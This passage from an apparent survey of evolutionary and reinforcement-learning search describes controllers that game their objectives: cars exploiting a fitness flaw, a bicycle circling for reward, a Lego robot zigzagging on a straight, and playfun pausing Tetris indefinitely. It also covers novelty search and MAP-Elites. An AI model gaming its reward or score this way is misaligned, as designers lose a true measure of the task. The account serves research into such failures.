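| Neural network with a clock | Elapsed time | 2 to 3 | Barely above 0 |
| Grid of preferred speeds and headings | Position, speed and heading | About 1, sometimes about 4 after 1,000 generations | 1 |
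| Neural network with a map position | Position, velocity, speed and heading | Mostly about 3, over 6 in at least one run | Slightly lower |

The scores are for 100 generations unless the table gives another number.

The search for a good list of commands got stuck for much the same reason as the cars at the hill. Each command applies at a set time, wherever the car is on the track. If a mutation improves the list by making the car accelerate at the start of a straight, the car reaches the next bend early, while its commands are still to drive straight on, and it hits the wall. To benefit from the better start, the search would have to change many later commands in the same offspring. Togelius and Lucas think this is why the scores rose so slowly. Many of the evolved cars stood almost still for long periods before they set off.

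The mutations were also very coarse. Each one randomly replaced up to 100 of the 500 commands, so only about one offspring in ten kept its first 50 commands intact.

In most runs, the network with a clock accelerated the car into the walls at just the right angle and speed to bounce around a little more than half of the track. It gave the same command for several hundred time steps in a row and changed it once or twice per trial at most. This was possible because Togelius and Lucas had modelled toy cars, which survive a crash and bounce off. From random starts, the same bounce no longer worked, and the evolved cars mostly drove in circles.

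The grid controller divided the track into squares of 20 by 20 pixels and stored a preferred speed and heading for each. A track of 400 by 300 pixels has 300 such squares, which makes 600 numbers to evolve. A car gets useful feedback only about the squares it enters. Some of these cars followed a sensible path for a while, then got stuck going back and forth between two squares whose stored values conflicted.

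The network with a map position reached the highest score in the table by exploiting a flaw in the fitness function. Its fittest controller drove into a box in the middle of the track, where it could get close enough to the aim points on the left side to raise its score without going around the box's left wall. A score above six should mean more than a full lap, so the score alone would have made this car look like the first real success.

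Only the fifth type learned to race well. Its inputs were the car's speed, three wall sensors, and the angle between the car's heading and the next aim point. The angle and reach of each wall sensor evolved together with the network. Such a controller receives almost the same readings at every left-hand bend, so what it learns at one also works at the others. A controller that receives map coordinates has to learn each bend separately. This probably explains much of the difference, although the fifth type was also the only one with an input that indicated which way to go.

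None of this tells us how the controllers would do on an unfamiliar track. Togelius and Lucas used a single track by design, and even their random starts all lay on the same stretch of it. Still, the random starts were enough to expose the bouncing cars, whose score dropped from between two and three to almost nothing. (Tests of lane-keeping systems vary the road itself.)

Competitions later let researchers compare their methods on the same task. Togelius, Lucas and colleagues (2008) describe one held at a 2007 conference on evolutionary computation and offer its results as a reference for later work. The championships that followed used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. *EVOR*, a paper on evolving a driver while it races, lists fixed rules, fuzzy logic and neural networks among the approaches researchers have tried in TORCS.

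### Robots that spin towards the light

In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) describe how they built eight small light-seeking robots and ran the evolution on the robots themselves, without a simulator or a central computer to select the parents. An electrified floor supplied the power. Each robot carried its own controller and passed parts of it on to the others, and better performers were more likely to do so. The robots spun towards the light, which looks as foolish as bouncing around a track, but they did their job, and the evolved controllers beat one that the team had designed by hand.

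One reason for working this way was to avoid simulator exploits: whatever the robots on the electrified floor did was physically possible.

The textbook solution comes from *Vehicles*, by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. When the light is on the left, the left sensor receives more of it, so the right wheel spins faster and the robot turns left, towards the light. The robot then corrects itself with small turns in either direction, which is why the two sides have to be so closely balanced.

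Some of the evolved robots backed into the light while facing the dark, and others spun. A spinning robot can move towards the light if its curve is wider while it is heading towards the light than while it is heading away. If the radius is 12 cm on the way towards the light and 10 cm on the way back, for example, each loop carries the robot 24 cm closer and then 20 cm back, a net gain of 4 cm. Evolution only has to make the curve slightly tighter or wider depending on how much light the sensors receive. Spinning controllers are so common in the search space that most lines of descent were likely to come across one, and could then improve it in small steps.

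Lehman and colleagues report that spinning had practical advantages, even though this robot drives about 69 cm for every 4 cm of progress. The spinning robot still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct its heading quickly enough. Spinning was also less affected by differences between individual robots. If one motor is slightly weaker than the other, a robot that depends on balanced motors veers off course, whereas a spinning robot only turns a little more or less. Evolution may have favoured this tolerance, because a controller could spread only if it also worked on other robots.

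A designer who sees a strange solution should test it under different conditions before rejecting it. The bouncing car failed as soon as its starting position changed by a few pixels and its heading by a few degrees, but the spinning robot kept working with faster motors and on different hardware. The robot's path looked odd only because people had expected something else, and the score had measured what they wanted.

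### Learned vehicles that kept collecting rewards

Degenerate driving does not require evolution. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a controller to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They used a form of Sarsa, a reinforcement-learning method that updates its estimates after every action, so it doesn't have to wait for a total score at the end of a trial. The controller keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′ and chooses its next action a′. In the basic version, it then updates the estimate:

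Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If an action turns out better than expected, the estimate rises and the controller becomes more likely to take it again.

In early experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in large circles around its starting point. If the goal is far away and each metre of approach earns one point, a bicycle on a circle with a radius of 20 metres earns 40 points a lap, because it comes 40 metres closer during one half and moves 40 metres away without penalty during the other. After 25 laps it has as many points as it would get from riding straight to a goal a kilometre away, and it can keep circling forever. Subtracting one point for each metre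 of retreat would reduce the total for a full lap to zero.

A physical Lego robot did something similar. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran the learning algorithm Sarsa on board a Lego Mindstorms robot and gave it two tasks. Later writers often retell the one in which the robot had to stay on a marked path. The robot repeatedly read its sensors, chose one of three movements, and earned a reward for being on the path. None of the movements kept it still, so Vamplew expected it to drive forward and learn to follow the bends.

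But the robot could zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two of the movements. It learned to go back and forth along the straight part at the start of the path, where it collected the reward without meeting a bend. Bends could only reduce its reward. If a robot that followed the whole path slipped off it for one step in ten, it would earn 0.9 points a step, while a robot that stayed on the straight would earn a full point.

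Rewarding progress along the path would have been the most direct fix, but the robot's few sensors could not measure it. Vamplew instead added a reward for choosing to move forward, which the robot could calculate from its own commands.

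## A maze in which the correct goal misleads the search

The scoring let the bicycle and the Lego robot collect rewards without doing their tasks. A search can also fail when the simulator is sound and only a controller that does the task can get the top score. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) scored robots in a maze by how close they ended to the goal. On the harder of two maps, the search hardly ever produced a robot that reached it. When they removed the goal from the score, the search nearly always produced one.

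### The robot and its two mazes

The robot is a simulated vehicle on a flat map. Six rangefinders each measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in a different direction. Four radar sensors each switch on when the goal lies in their slice of the surroundings, even if a wall is in between. A neural network turns these ten readings into two outputs, one that steers the robot and one that drives it forward or back.

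Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which changes a network's structure as well as its connection weights. It starts with small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection. It also groups similar networks into species that compete mostly among themselves, which gives new structures time to improve. The search therefore already had some protection against losing variety.

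Walls enclose both maps. The medium map has dead ends that bring the robot close to the goal, while the way through requires a weaving path. On the hard map, the robot has to pass through areas much farther from the goal before it can reach it. The fitness function is

f = b − d,

where d is the distance between the robot and the goal when time runs out, and b is a constant that keeps every score positive. A robot that ends within five units of the goal has solved the maze. Nobody gives the robot a route, so the search has to find a network that can drive through the maze using its own sensors.

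### Into the dead end

A small invented maze shows how this score can mislead the search. The robot starts at the point (0, 0), the goal is at (50, 60), and b is 100. From the start, a corridor leads to a fork at (30, 10). One branch heads almost straight for the goal but stops at a wall at (50, 50), ten units short. The other runs sideways to (80, 10), up to (80, 60) and back to the goal.

A robot that never moves scores 22. One that reaches the fork scores 46, and one that drives into the dead end scores 90. Once a controller ends its run against the wall of the dead end, every small change to the controller lowers the score, because a robot that stops a little earlier or a little to one side is farther from the goal. A robot that takes the other branch as far as the first corner scores only 42.

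The correct route is about 162 units long. A robot following it scores as well as one in the dead end only after 152 units, so selection discards nearly all robots that complete only part of the route. The compass probably adds to the problem, because the simplest useful network turns the robot towards the goal and drives it forward into the dead end.

Fitness here is deceptive because rising scores lead the search into a dead end, even though only a robot at the goal gets the maximum score of 100. A larger population doesn't help much, because it soon fills with descendants of the robot in the dead end, much as one car's descendants can take over a population stalled at a hill.

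### Rewarding robots for ending somewhere new

The idea for an alternative came from Picbreeder, a website where people breed images by picking the ones they like. Lehman and colleagues recount that Stanley had started from something like an alien's face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now resembled wheels. A few generations later he had bred a picture of a car. A search that scored images on their likeness to a car would probably have discarded the alien face.

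Novelty search applies this to controllers. It needs a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a controller did. In the maze, the descriptor is the robot's end point. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Run every controller and record its end point.
2. Find the k nearest end points among the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
3. Score the controller by its mean distance to them, ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is its end point and μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours.
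4. Add the controller to the archive if ρ is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the controllers with the highest ρ, and stop when one of them happens to reach the goal.

Lehman and Stanley used the 15 nearest neighbours and measured distance as the square of the straight-line distance.

Suppose that k = 2 in the invented maze and that five earlier robots ended at (0, 0), (4, 0), (50, 50), (52, 50) and (50, 48). The first two stayed near the start, and the other three drove into the dead end. Three new robots now finish their runs.

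| End point | Score for closeness | Squared distances to the two nearest | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (51, 50), in the dead end | 90 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), beside the start | 23 | 4 and 4 | 4 |
| (80, 10), first corner of the correct route | 42 | 2,344 and 2,384 | 2,364 |

A search that rewards closeness to the goal breeds from the robot in the dead end, while novelty search breeds from the one at the corner. Novelty scores near the corner soon fall. A second robot that ends at (81, 10) scores 1,203, because one of its neighbours is now very close, and a third at (80, 11) scores 1.5. From then on, robots from this part of the maze have to go farther to score well, and the next unexplored stretch leads towards the goal.

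The archive prevents the search from repeatedly returning to the same areas. Without it, an area would count as new again as soon as the last robot that ended there had dropped out of the population.

### What happened in the mazes

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each map, with up to 250,000 evaluations (simulated runs of one controller) per attempt. As a check, they also ran NEAT with random scores, so that chance alone decided which controllers had offspring.

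| Selection by | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 solved, 56,334 evaluations on average | 3 of 40 solved |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 solved, 18,274 evaluations on average | 39 of 40 solved, 35,109 evaluations on average when successful |
| Chance | 21 of 40 solved | 4 of 40 solved |

On the medium map, searching by the closeness score was slow but useful, since it always succeeded while chance failed about half the time. On the hard map, it was no better than chance. Counting failed runs, it used more than three million evaluations per solution there, compared with about 42,000 for novelty search.

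The two methods shared the same settings, so the difference came from what they rewarded. Novelty search also produced simpler controllers. Its solutions on the medium map had 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

The archive does not have to keep growing. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved the hard map in all 40 runs, taking 38,324 evaluations on average.

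A maze suits novelty search unusually well, so the researchers also tested it on a simulated two-legged robot in three dimensions. At first, a robot gets farthest by falling in a good direction, so a search can settle on falling instead of walking, as it did with Sims's towers. Each trial lasted up to 15 seconds and ended if the robot fell. The ordinary search scored the square of the distance covered, while novelty search compared where the robot's centre of mass was at each second.

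Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, and those from the ordinary search 2.88. The best robots travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the ordinary runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps. Novelty search found more real walking, although its results varied a lot from run to run and the gap was much smaller than in the maze.

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. It does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest passing its most promising results to an ordinary search. They also report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with closeness to the goal produced more exact ones.

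### Keeping the best controller of each kind

Quality-diversity search combines the two aims by making controllers compete on performance only against others of the same type. The best-known version, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), divides the range of possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best controller found so far for each.

In the invented maze, each cell could be a square of floor. The robot at the first corner scores 42, but it never has to compete with the robot in the dead end because they are in different cells. It keeps its place and is as likely as the other robot to become a parent. One of its offspring may reach the second corner and occupy a new cell, and later generations may continue in this way to the goal.

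In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries. The robot has 18 motors and a depth camera that estimates its speed. Its controller has 36 parameters, each with 21 possible values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible controllers.

The behaviour descriptor has six numbers, the proportion of time that each foot spends on the ground. The team rounded each to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search then filled them in a simulator of the undamaged robot:

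1. Create 400 random controllers, run each for five simulated seconds, and put it in the cell that matches its use of the feet.
2. Pick a controller from the map at random, copy it, and give each parameter a 5% chance of changing.
3. Run the copy and find its cell, which may not be its parent's.
4. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if it walked farther than the current occupant. Otherwise, discard it. Go back to step 2.

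The team stopped after 40 million controllers, or more than six years of simulated walking, which took a 16-core computer about two weeks. A finished map held about 13,000 gaits.

One cell, which seemed impossible to fill, called for the fastest gait in which each of the six feet touches the ground 0% of the time. Lehman and colleagues recount that the search filled it with a robot that flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. The robot's feet may touch the ground as it flips, but the first few tenths of a second were not counted, so that its starting position would not affect the measurement.

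Lehman and colleagues list this among the valid solutions rather than the exploits, which seems right because the gait satisfies the description of its cell and does not depend on an error in the physics. It might also be useful for a robot with six damaged feet. But a designer who had asked only for a fast robot would probably have called this gait degenerate.

### Walking again after an injury

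The map lets the physical robot recover without first working out what is broken. When its speed drops, the robot tries the gait that the map predicts will be fastest and measures its actual speed. If the prediction was 0.30 metres a second and the result is 0.05, the program lowers its prediction for that gait and, by a smaller amount, for gaits that use the feet in similar proportions. Then it picks the next gait to try.

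The technique is Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using a statistical model of all the earlier ones. For every gait x, the model holds a predicted speed μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and the robot tries the gait with the largest value of

μ(x) + 0.05σ(x).

Because the weight on σ is small, the search relies mostly on the predictions and explores only a little. It stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the best speed the model still predicts for any gait. Failed trials lower the predictions, so the robot doesn't keep looking for a speed that its damaged body can no longer reach.

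Cully and colleagues built eight separate maps and used each one five times in each of six conditions, 240 experiments in all. For comparison, they used a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time. These are the median speeds:

| Condition of the robot | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait chosen from the map (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
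| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot needed a median of 66 seconds and eight trials to recover. Cully and colleagues advertise recovery in under two minutes. Most runs achieved this, but the slowest 5% took 134 seconds or longer.

The hand-designed gait is easy to beat once a leg is lost, because it relies on all six. The map's value is clearer from a comparison in simulation, where ordinary Bayesian optimisation, working directly on the 36 parameters, did not find working controllers.

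The team also closed a loophole in the speed measurement. When a damaged robot flipped over, the camera software could report that it had moved several metres forwards or backwards. Somersaults would then have looked like the fastest gait, so the program counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero.

### Getting lost in a large space

Novelty search can fail because there are endless ways to be different and few of them are useful. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two outer walls from the hard map, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs. A robot could score well just by leaving in a slightly different direction from the others, without learning anything about the maze. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in two of 100 runs.

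Novelty search did worse when the robot could easily keep producing new behaviour that had nothing to do with the task. The number of dimensions in the descriptor mattered much less. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the enclosed map without slowing significantly. NEAT may have helped, since it tries simple networks first and a small network can't produce every kind of pointless wandering.

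A large space is hard for MAP-Elites to search because the number of cells multiplies with each added dimension. With five values per dimension, six dimensions make 15,625 cells and ten make almost ten million. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge that the algorithm needs a great many evaluations and try to reduce them. They reason that the best controllers of different kinds have much in common and probably lie in a small part of the parameter space, so the search can concentrate there.

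Using a grid means deciding in advance how far behaviour can range. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) needs no cells or preset bounds because it adjusts each candidate's fitness according to its competitors. It significantly outperformed existing methods on standard quality-diversity benchmarks and kept its advantage in high-dimensional behaviour spaces.

*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) proposes sharing the search between related tasks. Its representative test is still the deceptive maze, but the mazes now come in pairs: the same maze with two starting points, the same maze with two targets, or two different mazes. As in 2011, the end point is the descriptor and the goal does not affect the score.

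Even so, escaping one kind of dead end doesn't guarantee a good result. Quality-diversity search fell short in most of its runs on Mertan and Cheney's soft robots.

### Somebody has to choose the descriptor

Novelty search removes the goal from the score, but it still depends on the designer's choice of descriptor. The end point is a sensible choice in a maze because the task is to reach a place. When Lehman and Stanley used the closeness score as the descriptor instead, novelty search solved the hard map in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39. In the invented maze, a robot in the dead end at (50, 50) and one at (60, 60), on the last stretch of the correct route, are both ten units from the goal. This descriptor treats them as the same behaviour, so the robot on the correct route gets no credit for being somewhere new.

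A crude descriptor can work well if it preserves the differences that matter. With the hard map divided into a four-by-four grid, the search could distinguish only 16 end positions and took an average of 117,107 evaluations. That is about three times as many as with exact positions, but still far better than a search that usually fails.

Cully and colleagues similarly found that their six-legged robot recovered about as well with several other descriptors, including six measurements picked at random from a list of 63. The choice of descriptor mattered more for a robot arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin. Its descriptor was just the final position of the gripper. The arm succeeded every time in 12 of 14 damage conditions, but only 60% and 80% of the time in the other two. In those two, the movements that would have worked were outside the map, which Cully and colleagues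 attribute mainly to the descriptor.

Programs can now learn descriptors from data, so the designer doesn't have to name the dimensions, although the result still depends on the data used. *Dominated Novelty Search* also did well with learned descriptors.

*Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) used an outer search to learn the rules by which candidates in an evolutionary algorithm compete. Some of the learned algorithms were optimized only for high fitness, yet on a simulated walking task they kept about 40% as much diversity as MAP-Elites, while a standard genetic algorithm kept less than 10%. Keeping variety apparently helps a search reach high fitness, even when only fitness is rewarded.

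### More variety, more exploits

A search that tries everything will also trigger the simulator's bugs. The evidence for this is anecdotal, but the mechanism is simple. In the room with the faulty wall, a collision throws the robot 40 metres, while no run without the bug gets beyond 7.5. The thrown robot lands at least 32 metres from the end point of every such run, which makes it very novel. Novelty search would therefore breed from it, even with no score for distance travelled.

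Lehman and colleagues describe how Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Ecarlat and colleagues then disabled the gripper so it could not open or close, expecting the arm to push the box about clumsily. The search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper's fingers open and left the box held firmly between them. The arm could then carry the box almost anywhere, which defeated the purpose of the experiment.

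In the maze with the faulty wall, a search for a single winner discards the robot that used the door. MAP-Elites keeps both that robot and the one that exploited the wall if its cells are end positions, so a designer who rejects one still has the other.

But somebody has to tell the exploits from the legitimate behaviours. Each cell's score is only the best for that kind of behaviour, so a modest exploit in an unusual part of the map doesn't stand out as the 40-metre throw does. Watching every gait in one of the six-legged robot's maps for five seconds each would take about 18 hours.

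## Speedrun tools and automatic players for old console games

Speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible, look for exploits on purpose. Some prepare their runs in an emulator, software that reproduces a game console closely enough to run its games. Karl Sims's creatures had no physical counterpart, but people can test an emulator run on the real console. The run should work there if it exploits a bug in the game, and fail if it exploits an error in the emulator.

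### How a tool-assisted speedrun is made

In 2003, a video of a player known as Morimoto finishing *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 11 minutes circulated on the web. The video showed a tool-assisted speedrun, a sequence of game inputs built frame by frame in an emulator, usually to finish a game as fast as possible. Linux Journal's *Meet TASBot, a Linux-Powered Robot Playing Video Games for Charity* recounts that Morimoto had one close call after another, never died, and collected 99 lives with apparent ease. Casual viewers could not easily tell that the video came from an emulator.

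Most of the games in this section ran on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s console that shows about 60 frames a second. Its controller has eight buttons, so the input for one frame fits in one byte. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, explains that emulation is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting point always produce the same game. An emulator can also save the console's complete state and return to it later.

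These two properties let people edit a run like a text. If Mario lands slightly too late, they reload a saved state, change one button press and try again, without altering anything before that point. The finished run is a file that lists the buttons pressed in every frame. *The Gold Split #18*, an introduction on speedrun.com, explains that other people download this file and replay it to check that they get the same result.

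Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) stress in *We Call This Controller Skip* that people make these runs by hand, without AI search. That is the usual practice, but some people have used a search program for part or all of the work.

### Why no program can try every input

The simplest program would try every possible input and keep the fastest. With one button, each frame offers two choices, so 30 frames, or half a second of play, offer 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 sequences. This is the billion that TASVideos' *Brute-force script for short, well-defined goals* gives as the reason why such searches fail. (TASVideos is a website that publishes tool-assisted speedruns.)

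Murphy's emulator needed about half a millisecond per frame. With one button, there are about a billion possible sequences of 30 frames, and running them all would take about six months. Saving the state at every branch, so that no opening is emulated twice, would cut this to about 12 days. But each further frame doubles the time, so a full second of play would take 37 million years. With all eight buttons, there are more than four billion sequences after four frames.

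The script on TASVideos avoids this problem by searching only the timings that its user considers plausible. The worked example searches for a wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.*, in which Mario jumps at a wall and then jumps again off its face. Mario runs left from the start. The first jump can begin on any of 15 frames and last for any of 13 lengths, and the second can begin on any of four frames. This gives 15 × 13 × 4 = 780 combinations, which would take about 35 seconds to search at the speed of Murphy's emulator. The user already has to know what a wall jump looks like, so the script is good for refining known tricks but poor at discovering new ones.

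TASVideos members also debated genetic algorithms in the discussion *Lua Brute Force Bot*. One member proposed mutating a complete run and keeping the fastest offspring. Another objected that fewer than one mutated run in a thousand would still finish the game. That figure was a guess, but the concern is reasonable, because a mutation can change Mario's position, and the later inputs were chosen for his original one. Togelius and Lucas's lists of driving commands had the same weakness. A third member suggested starting from the best human attempt and using short goals instead, such as getting as close as possible to the next pipe.

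### Working out what counts as winning

Murphy wrote two programs to play NES games without anyone explaining the rules to them. Learnfun works out a score from a short recording of a person playing, and playfun searches for inputs that raise this score.

The NES has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, and games usually keep important facts at fixed places in it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, one byte holds the number of lives, another the world and another the level. Murphy assumed that winning always increases some value like these.

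A single byte does not always track progress. When the player advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level byte falls from 4 to 1. The pair (world, level) still rises if the program compares worlds first and compares levels only when the worlds are equal, much as people sort dates by year and then by month. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order.

Learnfun builds longer lists of bytes on the same principle:

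1. Start with an empty list.
2. Find every byte that could go at the end of the list without making the order fall anywhere in the recording, and that makes it rise at least once.
3. Add one of these bytes at random and go back to step 2. Stop when no byte qualifies.

Each finished list is one objective. Even a useful value such as Mario's horizontal position falls when he has to step back from an obstacle. Murphy therefore had learnfun build many objectives, some from the whole recording and others from a tenth of it or from widely spaced frames.

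Every objective also gets a weight. Let V(t) be the share of the objective's recorded values that lie below its value at frame t, so that V runs from 0 to almost 1. The weight is

w = V(last frame) − V(first frame),

or zero if the difference is negative. An objective that starts at its lowest value and ends at its highest weighs almost 1, while one that ends lower than it began counts for nothing.

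This procedure does not distinguish bytes that matter to a player from those that merely go up. The score can therefore include a game's internal frame counter and the byte that tracks the position in the background music, because both rise steadily.

### Forty possible futures

Learnfun also extracts moves from the recording. It cuts the player's inputs into motifs of 10 frames (a sixth of a second) and gives more weight to those the player used often. This excludes most useless input, such as pressing left and right together or changing buttons 60 times a second.

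Playfun keeps 40 futures, which are sequences of motifs between 50 and 800 frames long. It repeats the following steps:

1. Take the first 10 frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. Play each candidate from the current saved state, then try all 40 futures after it, and compare the memory at the end with the memory at the start.
3. Commit to the candidate with the largest total gain, counting only the futures in which objectives went up.
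4. Score each future by its results after all the candidates. Drop the five worst, and replace seven other poor ones with altered copies of the best.
5. Extend the futures with random motifs and go back to step 1.

The futures therefore evolve while the game goes on.

A search needs to look ahead because Mario's death often becomes unavoidable well before it happens. Once he is running at an enemy or has jumped too short to clear a pit, no input can save him, and the game's memory hardly changes until he reappears at an earlier point in the level. A search that scores only the next move therefore misses deaths that it could have avoided a second earlier.

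The method requires a great deal of emulation. For every 10 frames of play, it tests 40 candidates, each followed by 40 futures of about 400 frames. That makes about 640,000 frames, which take one process more than five minutes to emulate. Murphy spread the work over as many as 12 processes and stored results so that the emulator did not repeat identical steps. An hour of computing then produced about 1,000 frames, or 16 seconds of play.

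### Mario gets stuck

Murphy's first version, which had no motifs or futures, tried all 256 button combinations for one frame, kept the best and moved on to the next. At best, Mario twitched in place. One frame of input rarely changes how far he has got by the next frame, so the score gave almost no guidance. Clearing a pipe, for example, requires holding the jump button for 40 to 50 frames, and after the first frame Mario is no closer to the other side.

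A later version of Playfun sometimes did nothing. The program raised the weight of motifs that seemed to bring progress, and pressing no buttons usually seemed to bring a little, because the frame counter and the music kept advancing. More futures then consisted of waiting, which gave waiting more chances to earn credit, until no other futures were left. The population had lost its variety, as had happened with the evolved cars at the hill. Murphy limited the weight of any single motif and made sure that some futures were always completely random.

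The coin ledge in World 1-2 was much harder. Mario has to pass under a low overhang just as enemies come out from beneath it, and soon afterwards he can jump to a ledge with four coins. Coins add to the game's score, which is part of many objectives, so he jumped up. But the ledge ends at a wall, and to continue he has to turn around and drop to the ground. He stayed and jumped against the wall until time ran out. The counters kept rising there, and a bug let the screen scroll slightly although he made no progress.

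This looks just like the dead end in Lehman and Stanley's maze, and Murphy treated it as a problem with the search. He spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of processor time trying to fix it, without success. He added backtracking, in which playfun went back several hundred frames and tried to replace everything it had done since. Some of the replacements swapped left and right, in the hope that Mario would walk off the ledge.

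Murphy found the real fault while writing the paper on a plane. The code calculated each weight as if the objective had started at zero, so the weight was V(last frame). An objective that rose from 0.90 to 0.95 got a weight of 0.95 instead of 0.05. One that fell from 0.90 to 0.50 should have had no weight but got 0.50. As a result, objectives that carried little information about progress, or moved in the wrong direction, strongly influenced every decision.

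During the trip, the old version had used about a thousand processor hours to reach the ledge, take the coins, run out of time, lose all its lives, start again and return to the same ledge. With the weights corrected, Mario took the coins, jumped down almost immediately and finished the level on the first attempt. Murphy had run the corrected program only about three times when he wrote this, but it finished World 1-2 each time. He concluded that a simpler search might be enough and that he should focus more on the objectives.

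Leaving the ledge still meant losing some progress. Presumably, with the corrected score, a future that went back and then onwards scored higher than one that stayed.

After finishing World 1-2, Mario immediately jumped into the first pit of World 1-3. Murphy believes this future scored best of the 40. Dying set Mario back by only one screen, and the objectives did not include the number of lives. In *Bubble Bobble*, the player's dinosaur also wasted its first lives, because dying was a quick way to get back to its starting corner.

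The program failed at other games for different reasons. Its Pac-Man died with 13 dots left on the first level, when none of the futures it considered reached a dot any more and the score gave it nothing else to aim for. In *The Karate Kid*, the main goal is to reduce the opponent's health, but learnfun could only track values that go up.

### A stomp from below and a paused game

Playfun also found exploits. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario normally defeats a Goomba, a small walking enemy, by landing on it, and touching one in any other way hurts him. In one run, he bounced off a Goomba up towards the feet of another, but had started to fall just before they touched. The game counts any contact while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is above him. He survived, and the extra bounce carried him onto a platform he could not otherwise have reached.

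This bug belongs to the game. The game's code checks which way Mario is moving and not where the enemy is, and the console runs the same code. The emulator reproduced the game correctly, bug included, so the stomp is not a simulator exploit. (Evolution strategies later found a similar kind of bug in the Atari game *Q\*bert*.)

In *Tetris*, playfun exploited the scoring without needing a bug. The player has to pack falling pieces into complete rows, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Murphy judged that playfun placed the pieces worse than random, and it completed no rows. He suspects that it stacked them as fast as possible because the game gives a few points for each piece placed. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused it and never resumed.

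Losing would probably have lowered many of the objectives, while pausing left them unchanged. Playfun could pause only because Murphy had pressed the start button in his recording to get through the menus, so the motifs included it.

Pausing was also useful in *Bubble Bobble*. On its last life and in a bad position, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, and tried random futures until it found a good one. Then it resumed and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy thinks the pause looked like modest progress because the music position kept advancing. He did not like the idea of simply banning the start button, and suggested letting the program skip a turn while it looked for better futures.

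### A genetic algorithm inside the emulator

In July 2022, a TASVideos member called tom_mai78101 released a genetic algorithm bot for BizHawk, an emulator that many speedrunners use. The bot follows the suggestion to use short goals. The user picks a saved state, a number of frames, a probability for each button, and a memory address whose value the bot should maximize or minimize. The bot then evolves input sequences, starting from random ones.

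One user tried the bot on a difficult stretch of 100 frames, with the player character's horizontal position as the score. A first attempt by hand had reached 715. The bot reached 730 after 75 generations and had not improved by generation 180. The user then removed a few presses of the left button by hand and got 741.

The bot contributed 15 of the 26 units, and a person contributed the other 11 with an edit that seems obvious in hindsight. If removing a single left press was already an improvement, the bot had not reached a local optimum and had just failed to try the right small change. If several presses had to be removed at once, the bot needed to make those changes together by chance, like the cars that needed two new parts. The user was pleased because a few minutes of work had produced a good result.

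Another user reported that the bot had helped find a new clip in the Game Boy game *Pac-in-Time*. A clip is a way of getting into or through something that should be solid. This report is the most interesting because the user had not told the bot what trick to look for.

A third case shows how much can depend on where a search stops. The bot's inputs for one level ended with a jump into a flower, just after the last frame the bot had scored. The jump neither gained nor lost time, but without it the next level takes several more frames to load. The bot could not measure this, and the user called it luck.

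The evidence that the bot beats random search is weak. In its author's test, the bot moved Mario five pixels farther in 30 frames than BizHawk's existing Basic Bot, which does not breed its attempts. Each bot ran once, for about 15 minutes, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

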